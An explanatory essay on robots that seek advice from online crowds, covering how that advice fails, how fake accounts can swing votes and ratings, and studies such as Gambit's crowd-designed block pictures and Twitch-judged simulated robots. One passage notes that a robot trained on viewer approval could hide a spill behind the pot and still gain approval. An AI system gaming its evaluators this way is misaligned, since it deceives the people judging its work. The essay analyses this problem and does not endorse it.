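# Robots that ask online communities for help: how the advice goes wrong and how a robot should weigh it

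## Why a robot would ask strangers, and the ways their answers fail

A robot that meets something nobody prepared it for can ask people or programs online and act on their answers. Suppose a household robot has to empty an electric pressure cooker, a sealed pot that cooks with trapped steam. The robot has handled saucepans but never a pressure cooker, and it doesn't know that a metal pin in the lid drops once the pressure has gone. While the pot is still under pressure, the robot posts a photo of it to a site where strangers answer questions for a few cents each, and asks, "Has the pressure gone, so that the lid can come off?"

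The cooker is a novel situation for this robot, meaning a task, object or setting unlike those in its training or programming. An adviser is any person or system that answers the robot's question. A crowd is a large group of advisers who are strangers to the robot and its owner.

### Why training does not cover the kitchen

Engineers train many current robots on recorded examples, from which the robot learns a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. This is difficult because there are so many situations. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (Felix and Yanase, 2026) describes each one as a combination of the robot's own state, the task and the surroundings, so a familiar task in an unfamiliar kitchen counts as new. Most combinations are rare, but the rare ones together make up a large share of what a robot meets. Felix and Yanase work for a company that is building its own robot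 and data platform, so this diagnosis suits their business, but the robotics company Physical Intelligence, in *π0.5* (2025), also called generalization to new settings and objects the biggest challenge in the field.

Robots have quickly improved at doing chores in unfamiliar homes. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says its machine finished 56% of whole tasks in homes absent from its training data, against 9% for a comparable model without the same pretraining. The figures, reported in Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*, have not been independently reviewed. The chores were tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds, none of which involves steam. In a broader test, *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 5,699 paired comparisons at 124 sites and found that every system struggled to complete open-world tasks reliably. On a humanoid robot,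 no policy completed any of five tasks, even after training on 100 demonstrations of each.

Asking someone who knows the pot lets the robot learn from accidents that other people had or avoided, instead of by experimenting. Trial and error works well where failures do little harm and the learner can start again, as in a video game. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that the physical world has no simple reset, since cancelling a task does not undo what the robot has already done. A lid that comes off too early can scald somebody on the first trial. Simulation would make the failures harmless, but it needs an accurate model of this particular pot, which is more or less what the robot lacks.

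Often, a robot should read the manual instead of asking strangers. *RealAppliance* (2025) observes that earlier systems planned from a large model's common sense, which rarely matches a specific appliance. ApBot, the system in *Robot Operation of Home Appliances by Reading User Manuals* (2025), uses the manual and its camera to operate appliances that are new to it. The paper traces 18 failed instructions, attributing 15 to a faulty model of the appliance or the goal and three to a misidentified button or panel. ApBot also doesn't cover opening doors or taking things out of the appliance. A robot that learns from the manual which button to press can still be unable to open the lid.

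A person with experience can fill that gap. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes a San Francisco cleaning service, Tau Robotics, whose technicians watch through the robots' cameras and step in when a machine gets stuck. Staff are accountable and the company can train them, but a dozen technicians may not include anyone who owns this cooker, while a large crowd probably does. Felix and Yanase make the same argument about training data: the rarer a situation, the more contributors it takes to reach it. The argument seems to carry over to live questions, though nobody has vetted the crowd that answers them.

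### Who answers, and in what form

A robot can ask crowd workers, who are paid a small fee per task through a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or volunteers on a forum or social network, who answer out of interest or for fun. It can also consult a web page, but that page was written before the question, for human readers, and perhaps about last year's model of the cooker. The adviser can also be a program, such as a vision model that reads the pin's position off the photograph, or a skill that another robot's owner uploaded. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for combining unreliable answers, treats people, trained models and fixed rules alike as annotators with different error rates. A robot can do the same, but it should count five answers from the same program as little more than one.

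Answers differ in how much they leave the robot to work out. A label only names something, as in "still under pressure" or "that part is the steam valve". A suggested action gives the next move. In *CrowdMAPS* (Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues, 2026), remote helpers suggested actions by dragging a picture of a robot arm around a 3D reconstruction of the scene until the gripper sat where they thought it should go next. The median time per suggestion ranged from 7 to 12 seconds, though the researchers used the suggestions afterwards as training data and no robot was waiting for them. A demonstration shows the finished result or the steps to it, like a video of someone taking off the lid. Written instructions describe the steps in words. For *Crowdsourcing Task Traces for Service Robotics*, Porfirio, Sauppé and colleagues (2024) collected 207 such sequences for household tasks from Mechanical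 Turk workers. Evaluative feedback judges what the robot did, or compares two outcomes, without saying what to do.

These forms also differ in timing. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, distinguish guidance, which concerns future actions, from feedback, which concerns past ones. They use "advice" only for teaching in which the teacher does not perform the task, which excludes demonstrations, but the wider usage suits a robot that has to take whatever a stranger offers. Feedback can help a robot improve at folding towels, but it is a poor way to learn to open a pressure cooker for the first time, because it arrives after the lid is off. Najar and Chetouani also separate general advice, which holds whatever the state of the task, from contextual advice, which depends on the moment. "Never open it while the pin is up" is general, while "No, not yet" applies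 only to the pot as it was in the photograph.

### Six ways for an answer to go wrong

A well-meaning adviser can look carefully and still misread the picture because glare on the lid hides the pin. Remote helpers are more prone to this than someone standing in the kitchen. *RoboCrowd* (2024) notes that people who steer a robot through a web interface can have trouble with precise tasks because they lack depth perception and objects block their view. CrowdMAPS suggests that the task matters too. Of its 47 helpers, 78.7% had no experience with robot arms. A researcher checked every suggestion and accepted 98% of those for lining up a peg with a hole, but only 51% for a longer job with a drawer and a cube. The researcher also rejected moves that might have worked but departed from the strategy chosen for the task, so the 49% rejected can't be read as the helpers' error rate.

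Sometimes many advisers share a misconception. People who grew up with stovetop pressure cookers may know that pouring cold water over the lid lowers the pressure quickly, and recommend it for an electric cooker, where it can send water into the electronics. They answer in good faith and without consulting each other, so to the robot their agreement looks the same as agreement among people who are right.

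A careless or spam answer has nothing to do with the pot. A worker who earns the same few cents for any answer has a reason to click "yes" on every question and move on.

Some advice is correct for a human body but wrong for the robot's. "Tilt the lid away from your face" protects a person, but a robot with a camera on its wrist would be holding the camera in the steam. Felix and Yanase mention the same difficulty with videos of people doing chores, which transfer less well because human hands and viewpoints differ from a robot's. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (2017) reports that what simulated robots could learn about the meaning of commands from a given amount of crowd effort depended on their build. This failure is hard to catch by asking more people, since nearly all of them have the same kind of body.

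People tend to think first of trolls, advisers who give bad answers on purpose. A troll sees that the pin is up and writes that these lids always stick and just need force. Unlike the careless worker, the troll has to know, or at least guess, the right answer to avoid it reliably.

Finally, one person can pose as many advisers by using several accounts, which is called a Sybil attack. The person may want to make a lie look popular, or may only want to be paid more than once. Spammers with several accounts turned up in a study in which a robot asked crowd workers for designs.

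### What a vote can absorb

The obvious defence is to ask several advisers and take the majority answer. Ibrahim and colleagues trace this idea to the statistician Francis Galton, who observed in 1907 that a crowd at an auction had collectively guessed the weight of an ox with great accuracy. They also note that a plain majority vote depends on the assumptions that the advisers are equally reliable and statistically independent. Reliability here means the probability that an adviser's answer is correct, and independence means that one adviser's mistake makes another's no more likely.

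Suppose both assumptions hold, and five advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question. The majority is right when at least three of them are. Exactly three can be right in ten ways, each with probability 0.7³ × 0.3², for a total of 0.309. The probability that exactly four are right is 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3, or 0.360, and the probability that all five are right is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. These add up to 0.837, so the majority is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for a single adviser.

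Now one person opens three accounts and votes for the wrong answer with each. The honest advisers are exactly as good as before.

| Honest advisers who are right | Chance | Result with five votes | Result with three fake votes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | right answer wins, 5–0 | right answer wins, 5–3 |
| 4 | 36% | right answer wins, 4–1 | tie, 4–4 |
| 3 | 31% | right answer wins, 3–2 | wrong answer wins, 5–3 |
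| 2 or fewer | 16% | wrong answer wins | wrong answer wins |

The right answer wins outright only 17% of the time and ties 36% of the time. In the remaining 47% of cases, a clear majority tells the robot to open a pot that is under pressure.

Careless advisers do far less damage than hostile ones. In the five-vote example, the majority is still right 72% of the time if two of the advisers click at random, but only 34% of the time if those two always vote wrong. Random clicking does less harm because some of the random votes are correct, whereas every hostile vote cancels an honest correct one.

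More honest advisers would help if the attacker didn't add more fake accounts. With fifteen honest advisers against the three fake accounts, the right answer wins outright 72% of the time. But accounts are often easy to open. If the attacker opens nine, so that the fakes again make up three eighths of the votes, the right answer wins outright only 13% of the time and ties 17%. Guo and Kong (2024) reach a similar but more general result in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. They study how to combine judges' scores when a briber has bought some of the judges, assuming that the bribed judges know the truth, see the honest reports and collude. In their main setting, with two possible answers, the extra loss that the best rule suffers in the worst case depends on the proportion of adversaries, which a Sybil attacker controls, and not on the total number of judges.

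For one common measure of error, their best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest scores, where k is the number of adversaries, and average the rest. This is sensible for numerical scores, such as a gymnast's, but in a yes-or-no vote it removes equal numbers of votes from both sides. The same answer still wins, so the rule would not have helped the robot with the pressure cooker.

Advisers' answers can also fail to be independent without an attacker. Suppose all five advisers looked up the cooker on the same forum page, which is right 70% of the time, and repeated its answer. The vote would be 5–0, but it would still be right only 70% of the time. Had the five worked separately, and had "yes" and "no" been equally likely beforehand, a 5–0 vote would have been right nearly 99% of the time. The robot sees the same tally in both cases. Four of the five copied answers add no information,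 because anyone who knew the page's answer could have predicted them, so agreement among advisers who copied one source counts as a single vote. If only three copy the page, they still form a majority, and the other two can't change the outcome.

Shared misconceptions are worse than copying. If each adviser is right only 30% of the time on this kind of question, because most of them remember the stovetop cooker, then a majority of five is right 16% of the time and a majority of twenty-five about 2%. Each additional honest opinion makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. The robot can also cause shared errors itself. If it sends fifty people the same photograph with glare across the pin, it gives them all the same faulty evidence. Guo and Kong give the similar example of weather forecasters with the same type of instrument, whose readings may go wrong together depending on where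 and when they take them.

### What the robot has to settle

Questions can cost money and take up people's time and patience, so a robot must first decide whether to ask. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) warns that too many requests will overload a human operator, and reports that questions about the specific difficulty work better than requests to reword the task. "Is the metal pin up or down?" is likely to get better answers than "What do I do with this?", though to ask it the robot must already have worked out that the pin's position matters. A robot can learn when to ask. In *Learning When to Ask for Help* (2023), a small help policy chose between carrying on alone and calling a person. The best version achieved a 20 percent increase in a success score that accounts for path length, with a human interaction ratio of 21 percent. The helper was a cooperative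 human partner, so the study did not test what happens when the helper lies.

Once answers arrive, the robot has to decide whom to believe. If it knows nothing about the advisers, it can reasonably start by counting their votes equally. With a record of past answers, it can estimate each adviser's reliability and weight the votes to match. Ideally it does this separately for each kind of question, since someone who knows pressure cookers may know nothing about grippers. New accounts have no record, which is one reason Sybil attacks are hard to deal with.

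Najar and Chetouani describe a classic five-step scheme for machines that take advice: receive the advice, convert it into an internal representation, turn that into a usable form, add it to what the machine knows, and judge its value. Leaving judgment until last may work with a trusted teacher, but a robot with strangers' advice and a hot pot has to do some of the judging before its arm moves. In CrowdMAPS, a researcher inspected every suggestion for safety and physical sense, which a robot in a kitchen can't rely on. Tsai and colleagues discuss a robot that has to move a lamp whose cord may be looped through the handle of a glass pitcher. They recommend that it look from another viewpoint or ask the user before it touches anything.

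How much checking is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which a vote count doesn't measure. If the robot wrongly believes that the pot is still under pressure, it wastes ten minutes, but if it wrongly believes that the pressure has gone, somebody may get burned. If the burn is a hundred times as bad as the wait, the robot should open the lid only when it is at least 99% sure that the pressure has gone. A unanimous "yes" from five independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would make it only 98.6% sure. The robot could look for a sixth adviser, or it could move its camera and photograph the pin again.

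## A robot that asked crowd workers for designs

Early robots that consulted crowds asked for help with small tasks, such as outlining a can of soup. In *People Helping Robots Helping People*, Sorokin, Berenson and colleagues (2010) had a household robot called HERB photograph groceries it had no model of and send the pictures to Mechanical Turk. Workers outlined the objects, sorted the cut-out pictures into one pile per object, and graded the 3D models that software made from those pictures. HERB used the best-graded model to plan its grip. It got the object into a recycling bin in 85.7% of runs, and in 61.9% it did so without any slip, such as brushing the table. The researchers had checked every submission by hand and discarded the bad ones, so these success rates are for a robot given good advice.

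What advisers can see affects what they teach. In *Crowdsourcing for closed-loop control*, Osentoski, Crick and colleagues let 132 people around the world steer a small wheeled robot through a maze from their web browsers. Some watched live video, while the others saw only what the robot could detect, shown as a blue shape wherever its camera found a tag marking the route. The drivers with video finished 36% faster but hit the walls more than twice as often, and a robot that learned from them did worse than one that learned from the drivers with the restricted view. Crick, Osentoski and colleagues (2011), in *Human and Robot Perception in Large-scale Learning from Demonstration*, also found that people taught significantly better with the restricted view. Presumably drivers with video react to things the robot can't perceive, so the robot can't learn what prompted their actions.

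In 2012 another project explored giving a robot a Twitter account, where it would post clips of people doing simple physical actions and ask its followers to describe them. *Accelerating Imitation Learning through Crowdsourcing* (Chung, Forbes and colleagues, 2014) cites the grasping, maze and Twitter projects as forerunners of its own work at the University of Washington. The Washington robot made a larger request, for a complete design of something it had to build.

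### Building a tree out of blocks

The robot was Gambit, an Intel Labs Seattle arm with a gripper, precise enough to play chess. It had to build flat pictures of things such as trees and turtles from coloured blocks on a table, while a person handed it the blocks one at a time. People usually build with the blocks touching, which is hard for the arm because it must place each extra block right beside its neighbours. The arm also places blocks less precisely near the edge of its work area. Gambit may therefore be unable to build a picture that is easy for a person, and then it needs a different picture of the same thing.

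Chung and colleagues ran the whole procedure with a single user, who wanted a tree:

1. The user builds a tree from blocks and labels it. Red is "fruit", yellow is "trunk", green is "leaves", and there is no blue part. A depth camera above the table records the result.
2. The robot posts jobs on Mechanical Turk asking for trees with those parts. Workers click squares on a 9-by-9 grid that stands for the table, using up to 15 blocks of each colour.
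3. After a day of collecting, the robot fits a statistical model to the designs.
4. It uses the model to infer what the user's blocks represent.
5. It searches the crowd's trees and offers the user three candidates, each chosen by a different score.
6. The user picks one.
7. The robot builds it.

The user picked a tree that was easy to build and had good ratings from other workers, and the Gambit arm built it. When the researchers told the arm to copy the user's original tree instead, it failed.

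The statistical model ties an object's name to the names of its parts, and each part's name to small patterns of blocks:

P(c, p, f) ∝ P(c) × ∏ᵢ P(pᵢ | c) P(fᵢ | pᵢ)

Here c is the object ("tree"), pᵢ is the name of the part in colour i ("trunk"), and fᵢ counts how often each 1×1, 2×2 and 3×3 pattern of that colour appears in the design. The robot estimates the probabilities essentially by counting through the crowd's designs. If solid green squares often turn up in parts called "leaves", a new green square is probably leaves, which makes "tree" more likely. The user had already told the robot this was a tree, so step 4 mainly tested whether it could have worked that out. The researchers mixed in designs for eight other objects because the test would otherwise have been trivial. On those eight objects, the model's accuracy at naming all four parts was only beginning to mature at 800 designs,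 far more than one user would build.

### How the robot chose among a hundred turtles

A robot can count votes on a yes-or-no question, but a hundred workers asked to design a turtle may submit a hundred different designs, so Gambit had to search them for a good one. In the main experiment, Chung and colleagues collected 100 designs for each of eight objects (a car, person, house, flower, fish, snake, turtle and chick) and compared three scores, where lower is better.

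The difficulty score estimates how hard a design is to build. It is a weighted sum of two terms, one for the number of blocks and one for how close they come to the edge of the work area. The researchers set the weights empirically.

The ratings score is half difficulty and half dissatisfaction. Dissatisfaction comes from crowd workers' ratings of the designs, which they saw ten to a page and marked from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). The researchers averaged and rescaled the marks, then reversed them so that a popular design gets a low number.

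The similarity score is one quarter difficulty and three quarters visual distance from the user's own model. Visual distance is the number of blocks that differ between the two models after sliding one picture over the other to find the closest match. Sliding corrects for position but not direction, so a turtle facing the other way would count as a poor match.

Suppose a user has built a large turtle and the crowd sends back three designs. The numbers below are invented, and each ingredient ranges from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

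| Design | Difficulty | Dissatisfaction | Visual distance | Ratings score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four green blocks in a square | **0.10** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Small turtle with head and legs | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | **0.25** | 0.475 |
| Near copy of the user's large turtle | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.60 | **0.275** |

The robot builds the green square if it considers only difficulty. With the ratings score, it builds the small turtle, which scores 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. With the similarity score, it builds the near copy, which scores 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.275. The choice also depends on the weights, which Chung and colleagues say a system's designers can adjust as they prefer. If the weight on the ratings dropped from 50% to below about 27%, the robot would build the green square with the ratings score too.

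### What the crowd added

Three graduate students also built each of the eight objects, so the researchers could compare local designs with the crowd's. When the robot chose by difficulty alone, it found crowd designs that were easier to build than the students'. These designs didn't look much like what the user had built, and raters liked them less than the crowd designs that the robot chose by the other scores. When the robot also used the ratings, it chose designs that people preferred but that were harder to build.

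Part of this result was to be expected, because the researchers measured difficulty with the same formula the robot had used to choose, and the robot had 100 designs from the crowd but only three from the students. If students and crowd workers were equally good at designing, the easiest of the 103 designs would still come from the crowd 97% of the time. But getting more designs to choose from is also a real advantage of asking many people. Unlike a majority vote, which needs most of the votes to be right, a search can succeed with one good design in a hundred, provided the robot can recognise it.

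It is less certain that the formula matches what the arm can do. Chung and colleagues describe six attempts at construction. Gambit built the tree that the user chose, failed at the user's own tree, and completed two of four turtles from the crowd. The formula had marked all three failed designs as hard, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. The news release quoted in University of Washington's *Ask the crowd* describes the robot building the best models of each participant's shape, but in the paper, both the main experiment and the user study stopped before construction.

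In that user study, 11 students built the eight objects themselves and then rated the three crowd designs that the robot had retrieved for each. Designs chosen by the ratings score got the highest average for representing their titles, and designs chosen by the similarity score got the highest for imitating the students' own models. Designs chosen by difficulty alone came last on both questions. The researchers expected this pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant, so the study can't establish that users would prefer one method to another.

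### Which bad designs get through

Chung and colleagues collected designs without quality control and admit this left them open to spammers. Some submitted repeated data from several accounts, which is in effect a Sybil attack, though probably aimed at the fee and not at the robot. Others ignored the instructions. Chung and colleagues do not report how many spammers did either.

The difficulty score would filter out an honest worker's ambitious turtle that fills half the table, a design better suited to human hands than to the robot's gripper. But the score rewards laziness, because a worker in a hurry places as few blocks as possible, and designs with few blocks score best because they are easy to build.

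Attentive raters would catch the lazy design and the house labelled "turtle". The similarity score would catch most of these too, and strangers would find it hard to tamper with because the user supplies the model for comparison. But it only works if the user can already show the robot what the finished thing should look like. It would also rule out a good turtle seen from the side if the user's model was seen from above. And because distance has three quarters of the weight, the score can lead the robot back towards a model it couldn't build in the first place.

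The scores don't detect repeated designs, but repeats do limited damage in a search. If one person sends the same bad turtle from forty accounts, each copy still gets a bad score. The robot's owner has paid forty times for one design, and the robot has at most 61 different designs to search instead of 100. Repeats harm the statistical model more, because it learns by counting and treats the forty copies as separate evidence of what turtles look like.

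With ratings, the robot is back to something like a vote, and fake accounts can again change the result. In the invented example, suppose a spammer adds a design that is a single block in the middle of the grid, with a difficulty of 0.05. Ten honest raters give it 1 out of 5, the worst mark. If the robot converts an average mark m into dissatisfaction as (5 − m)/4, the block's ratings score is 0.525 and the small turtle beats it easily. Then the spammer opens five rating accounts and uses each to give the block a 5 and the small turtle a 1. The block's average rises from 1 to 2.33, and the turtle's falls from 4.6 to 3.4. The block now scores 0.36 and the turtle 0.40, so the robot chooses the block. If the robot used the median mark instead of the average, the spammer would need more fake raters. With honest marks of six 5s and four 4s for the turtle, the spammer would need ten.

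With Gambit, the user still makes the final choice and would presumably pick one of the other two candidates over the single block, because a user can tell at a glance whether a design looks like a turtle. But someone whose robot has never seen a pressure cooker may be no better than the robot at judging a stranger's method for opening it, and a bad method does more harm than a bad picture.

### When strangers grade strangers

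Using one group of crowd workers to check another predates the work on Gambit's turtles. The robotics company Willow Garage (2009) suggested it to researchers worried about the quality of answers from Mechanical Turk. This is attractive because, as Sorokin and colleagues point out, grading is usually much simpler than doing the task. They also warn that grading requires verified and trusted workers.

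Their own results support the warning. When anyone could take the jobs, about 21% of the outlines that workers drew around objects were bad, compared with 44% of the grades that workers gave to the finished 3D models. In a smaller trial, a short multiple-choice test on the instructions eliminated bad submissions for outlining and sorting, but the researchers did not yet have results for a test of graders. They suggest that a trusted supervisor could grade everything while the numbers are small, and later settle only disagreements between crowd graders. Scoring workers on their past work could also identify bad graders, if they stay long enough to build a record.

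Ratings from strangers can still be useful when the raters are trying. According to Popular Science, a team at Oregon State University paid internet users to rate photos of robot grasps from 1 to 5 for how secure they looked. A robot that learned from picking up real objects did only slightly better than one that learned from the ratings. In the Washington study, raters gave lower scores to designs that the robot had chosen purely because they were easy, which random clicking would not have done consistently.

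The Washington group also tried letting advisers rate their own work. In *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes* (Forbes, Chung and colleagues, 2014), 31 people repaired a recorded demonstration for situations where the robot could not reach some of its arm positions. The tasks were moving a foam object, moving a plate with two grippers, and packing two objects into a box. A two-armed PR2 robot then had 155 repairs to choose from for each task. It first discarded those that were out of reach in the new situation, then ranked the rest by the helper's own estimate of success, by closeness to the original demonstration, or by compactness (how near the gripper positions were to the objects).

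On the plate and packing jobs, when the robot chose a repair using the helpers' estimates, the repair worked in 7 of 10 physical tests for each job, compared with 6 of 10 when it chose by closeness to the original. Closeness did better on the foam object. There, the helpers had given the same high marks to repairs that worked and repairs that failed, and the robot broke the ties at random. Compactness was the worst guide on every job.

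These helpers came from the university's computer science and engineering mailing lists, worked in a lab and received a snack bar, so they had little reason to lie, whereas a spammer would claim 100% every time. The experiment also shows that a feasibility check establishes little. Every repair the PR2 tried was within its reach, but some failed because the gripper closed too far from the object, others because it hit the object, and others because its grip was too weak and the object fell.

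### Crowds as suppliers of training data

Gambit asked for designs in response to what its user was building, so when the user built a tree, it looked for tree designs. By 2025 and 2026, much of the crowdsourcing in robotics was instead used to collect training examples before a robot worked with any particular user. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) treats crowdsourcing as one of several ways to collect data, to be combined with remote control by trained operators and with synthetic examples.

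The crowd now often controls the robot directly. *COBALT* (2026) lets users control real and simulated robots remotely with their smartphones. People in nine countries used it to record more than 7,500 demonstrations in five days, at roughly 24 seconds each. Unlike Gambit, it has quality control, measuring each demonstration as it happens and automatically filtering out poor ones. Its developers also found that a structured training course for contributors significantly improved the data.

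Other companies film people instead of using robots. *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026) reports that Micro1, a company in Palo Alto, has about 4,000 contractors in 71 countries who strap cameras to their heads and record themselves doing chores. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes the same kind of work. The founder of another company, Objectways, told Yang that only about half of the footage his contractors submit is usable. One assignment described in the Los Angeles Times article *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) paid $80 for two hours. If half of that footage were unusable, each usable hour would cost $80 in wages.

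Companies have good reason to throw the rest away. Felix and Yanase cite evidence that policies trained on demonstrations from operators of mixed skill perform markedly worse than policies trained only on demonstrations from skilled operators. They add that paid collection reflects the choices of whoever designed the tasks. Contributors' choices can skew the data too. For one of the tasks in CrowdMAPS, in which remote helpers posed a virtual gripper, Song and colleagues let people refresh the page to get a different situation, and the hardest situations were left until the end of the session. A company collecting training data can pay someone to do those, but a robot that has posted one hard question to a site where everyone can skip it may get no answer, or only answers from people who didn't notice that it was hard.

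## Asking the public: a Twitch audience and Instagram users

Most unpaid strangers ignore the questions they are asked, but two research groups have tried to teach machines with their help. Neither group used a physical robot. University of Vermont researchers streamed simulated robots on Twitch, a site where people watch others play video games live, and let the viewers judge what the robots did. Stanford researchers built a software agent that asked Instagram users about their photos.

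### Judging jumps on Twitch

In *Robots can ground crowd-proposed symbols by forming theories of group mind*, Anetsberger and Bongard (2016) wanted robots to learn the meaning of words from people. They define a robot as understanding "jump" if it can predict how people who know the word will react to what it does when told to jump. To collect reactions, they recruited viewers through Reddit and streamed one robot at a time for 22 days in late 2015. The stream alternated hourly between a robot with three body segments and two hinges and one with seven segments and six hinges.

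Viewers typed commands into the chat, and every three minutes the most common one became the robot's command for the next three minutes. The simulation then ran six 30-second attempts, with the robot in a new colour each time. Viewers voted on whether it was obeying, for example by typing "by" if the blue robot was or "bn" if it wasn't. The colours matched votes to attempts, because the video reached viewers 10 to 20 seconds late and a vote could arrive after the attempt had ended. If a physical robot started to force the lid off a pressure cooker, the same delay would prevent viewers from objecting until the lid was off.

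For each attempt, the software randomly picked how far, how fast and in what rhythm each joint swung, regardless of the command. Viewers were therefore judging whether random movements happened to look like a jump. Only 28% of their votes were positive.

The stream drew 424 participants. The command that won most often was "jump", with 385 wins, followed by "walk forward", with 58. Viewers could have asked for things the robot could not do, but their most frequent commands suited its body. The simulation ran 57,108 attempts, of which at least 6,388 received feedback, for a total of 7,503 votes. Nearly nine in ten attempts got no reaction, and the researchers ended the stream when hardly anyone was visiting. A physical robot could not easily repeat this. At 30 seconds each, the attempts add up to almost 20 days of continuous random movement, and somebody would have to pick the robot up whenever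 it fell.

### How much one viewer could change

Anetsberger and Bongard turned the votes on each attempt into a score:

score = (yes − no) / (yes + no)

The score runs from −1, when every vote is "no", to +1, when every vote is "yes". It corrects for audience size, which is useful when some attempts have more viewers than others. But it discards the number of votes, so a single "yes" with no other votes gives the same score as fifty unanimous ones.

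This matters because there were only about 1.2 votes per rated attempt. Each of the 6,388 rated attempts got at least one of the 7,503 votes, which leaves 1,115 extra votes. At least 5,273 attempts, or 83%, therefore had only one vote, so for most of the data "the crowd's response" was one person's opinion. The table shows how a hostile viewer would affect the score.

| Honest votes | Score | After one hostile "no" | After two hostile "no" votes |
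|---|---|---|---|
| None | no score | −1 | −1 |
| 1 yes | +1 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 2 yes | +1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 yes | +1 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

A hostile viewer would have the most influence late at night, when nobody else was voting. Someone could cast 1,000 votes on attempts without other feedback in a little over eight hours, and would alone determine about 14% of all the scores. Anetsberger and Bongard mention no limit on how often one viewer could vote and no check for hostile viewers. One person could presumably also pick the command for everybody much of the time, because viewers entered only 8,943 suggestions, fewer than the number of three-minute periods.

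The damage also depends on which way the hostile viewer votes. About 78% of the rated jump attempts had only "no" votes, so someone who typed "no" every time would mostly have agreed with the honest viewers. False "yes" votes would have done more harm. To stop the robot from learning simply that people always disapprove, the researchers gave half the total training weight to attempts with at least one "yes". For the simpler robot, those were about 231 of 1,037 attempts. If a hostile viewer had added a "yes" to 100 of the others, about 30% of the attempts in the heavily weighted group would have been there because of a false vote. The weighting is reasonable when everyone is honest, but it also gives a false "yes" more influence.

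### Predicting approval

After the stream, Anetsberger and Bongard re-simulated the jump attempts and recorded which body segments touched the ground at each moment. They trained small neural networks to predict an attempt's score from this touch data alone. They repeated this 100 times for each robot, each time training on a random half of the attempts and testing on the rest.

The networks predicted viewers' reactions to unseen attempts better than networks with random connections did. They also did better on the real scores than on scores the researchers had shuffled among the attempts, so the touch data must have carried some information about what people would approve of. Both differences were significant for both robots (p < 0.001). These results don't show that the predictions were good, because the error measure doesn't translate directly into how often a network was right. The 100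 runs also kept reusing the same attempts, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Viewers also tended to approve more of attempts in which the robot spent less time touching the ground, which roughly fits the goal of jumping. The researchers could not tell whether the networks had learned this relationship or something subtler.

When a robot is learning what a word means, the audience's approval is close to the right thing to learn. "Jump" means what English speakers use it to mean, so if nearly all of them call a movement a jump, the robot can hardly be wrong to call it one too. Approval is a worse guide to opening a pressure cooker, because the steam in the pot doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A robot could learn to predict perfectly that viewers approve when the lid comes off in one smooth movement, and still be no better at knowing when to take it off. Viewers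 also judge only what the camera shows them, so a robot that hides a spill behind the pot gains as much approval as one that doesn't spill anything.

The same laboratory gave approval a larger role in its follow-up, *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language*. The researchers streamed ten kinds of simulated robot for 31 days in 2017, and this time the robots evolved. Viewers could say whether a robot was obeying and whether they liked it. When the software compared two robots, one won if it had the better record for both obedience and approval and had not had more attempts than the other. A slightly altered copy of the winner then replaced the loser. Even the most obedient robot could not beat a rival with a better balance of likes over dislikes.

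The designers also had to hold the audience's interest, so they kept adding robots with new behaviours and displayed the names of the most active viewers, who earned a point for each command or vote. In the Twitch Plays Robotics *FAQs*, they told viewers to think of the robots as pets and of a "yes" as a treat for obeying. But a careless vote earned as much as a careful one, so viewers could climb the list fastest by voting on everything.

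In the follow-up, the researchers call a robot safe if it can accurately predict how people will judge an action it is considering. They acknowledge that this is necessary but not sufficient, since a robot could predict that people will object to it breaking down a door and still do it. People can also misjudge the action. If most viewers share the stovetop misconception about cold water, a robot can correctly predict their approval and count as safe while it ruins an electric cooker.

 

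The researchers' choice of training data also made prediction easier than it would be in a kitchen. For each of eight kinds of robot, they used 100 attempts with only positive votes and 100 with only negative votes, so an attempt with a single vote could qualify. They left out attempts that viewers disagreed about, which are the cases where a robot most needs to know what people would think.

### Questions under other people's photos

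On Twitch the viewers chose what to teach. Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, let the machine choose what to ask. Over eight months, their agent posted questions under public Instagram photos, in five steps:

1. The agent takes a newly posted photo and writes a question about it.
2. Workers on Mechanical Turk check that the question isn't offensive or otherwise problematic.
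3. The agent posts the question as a comment, introduced as coming from a computer science research project.
4. A language model looks for an answer in whatever reply arrives.
5. The answer becomes training data for the agent's vision model, and the presence or absence of an answer becomes training data for choosing later questions.

Most earlier work on machines that choose their own questions assumed an oracle, someone who answers everything. Krishna and colleagues assumed that people would often not bother, and gave the agent two rewards to balance:

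R = α × R_interaction + (1 − α) × R_knowledge

R_knowledge is high when the vision model is uncertain of the answer, so it favours questions the agent can learn from. R_interaction is the estimated likelihood that people will give an informative reply, based on earlier successes and failures. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two.

For example, the agent might choose among three questions, with invented values. "What color is the shirt?" has a 0.6 chance of a reply, but the model's uncertainty about the answer is only 0.1. "Are these tools designed for someone left handed or right handed?" has only a 0.05 chance of a reply, but the uncertainty is 0.9. "What kind of bird is this?" has a 0.4 chance of a reply and an uncertainty of 0.7. If α is 1, the agent asks about the shirt, and if α is 0, it asks about the tools. If α is 0.5, it asks about the bird, which scores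 0.55, compared with 0.475 for the tools and 0.35 for the shirt.

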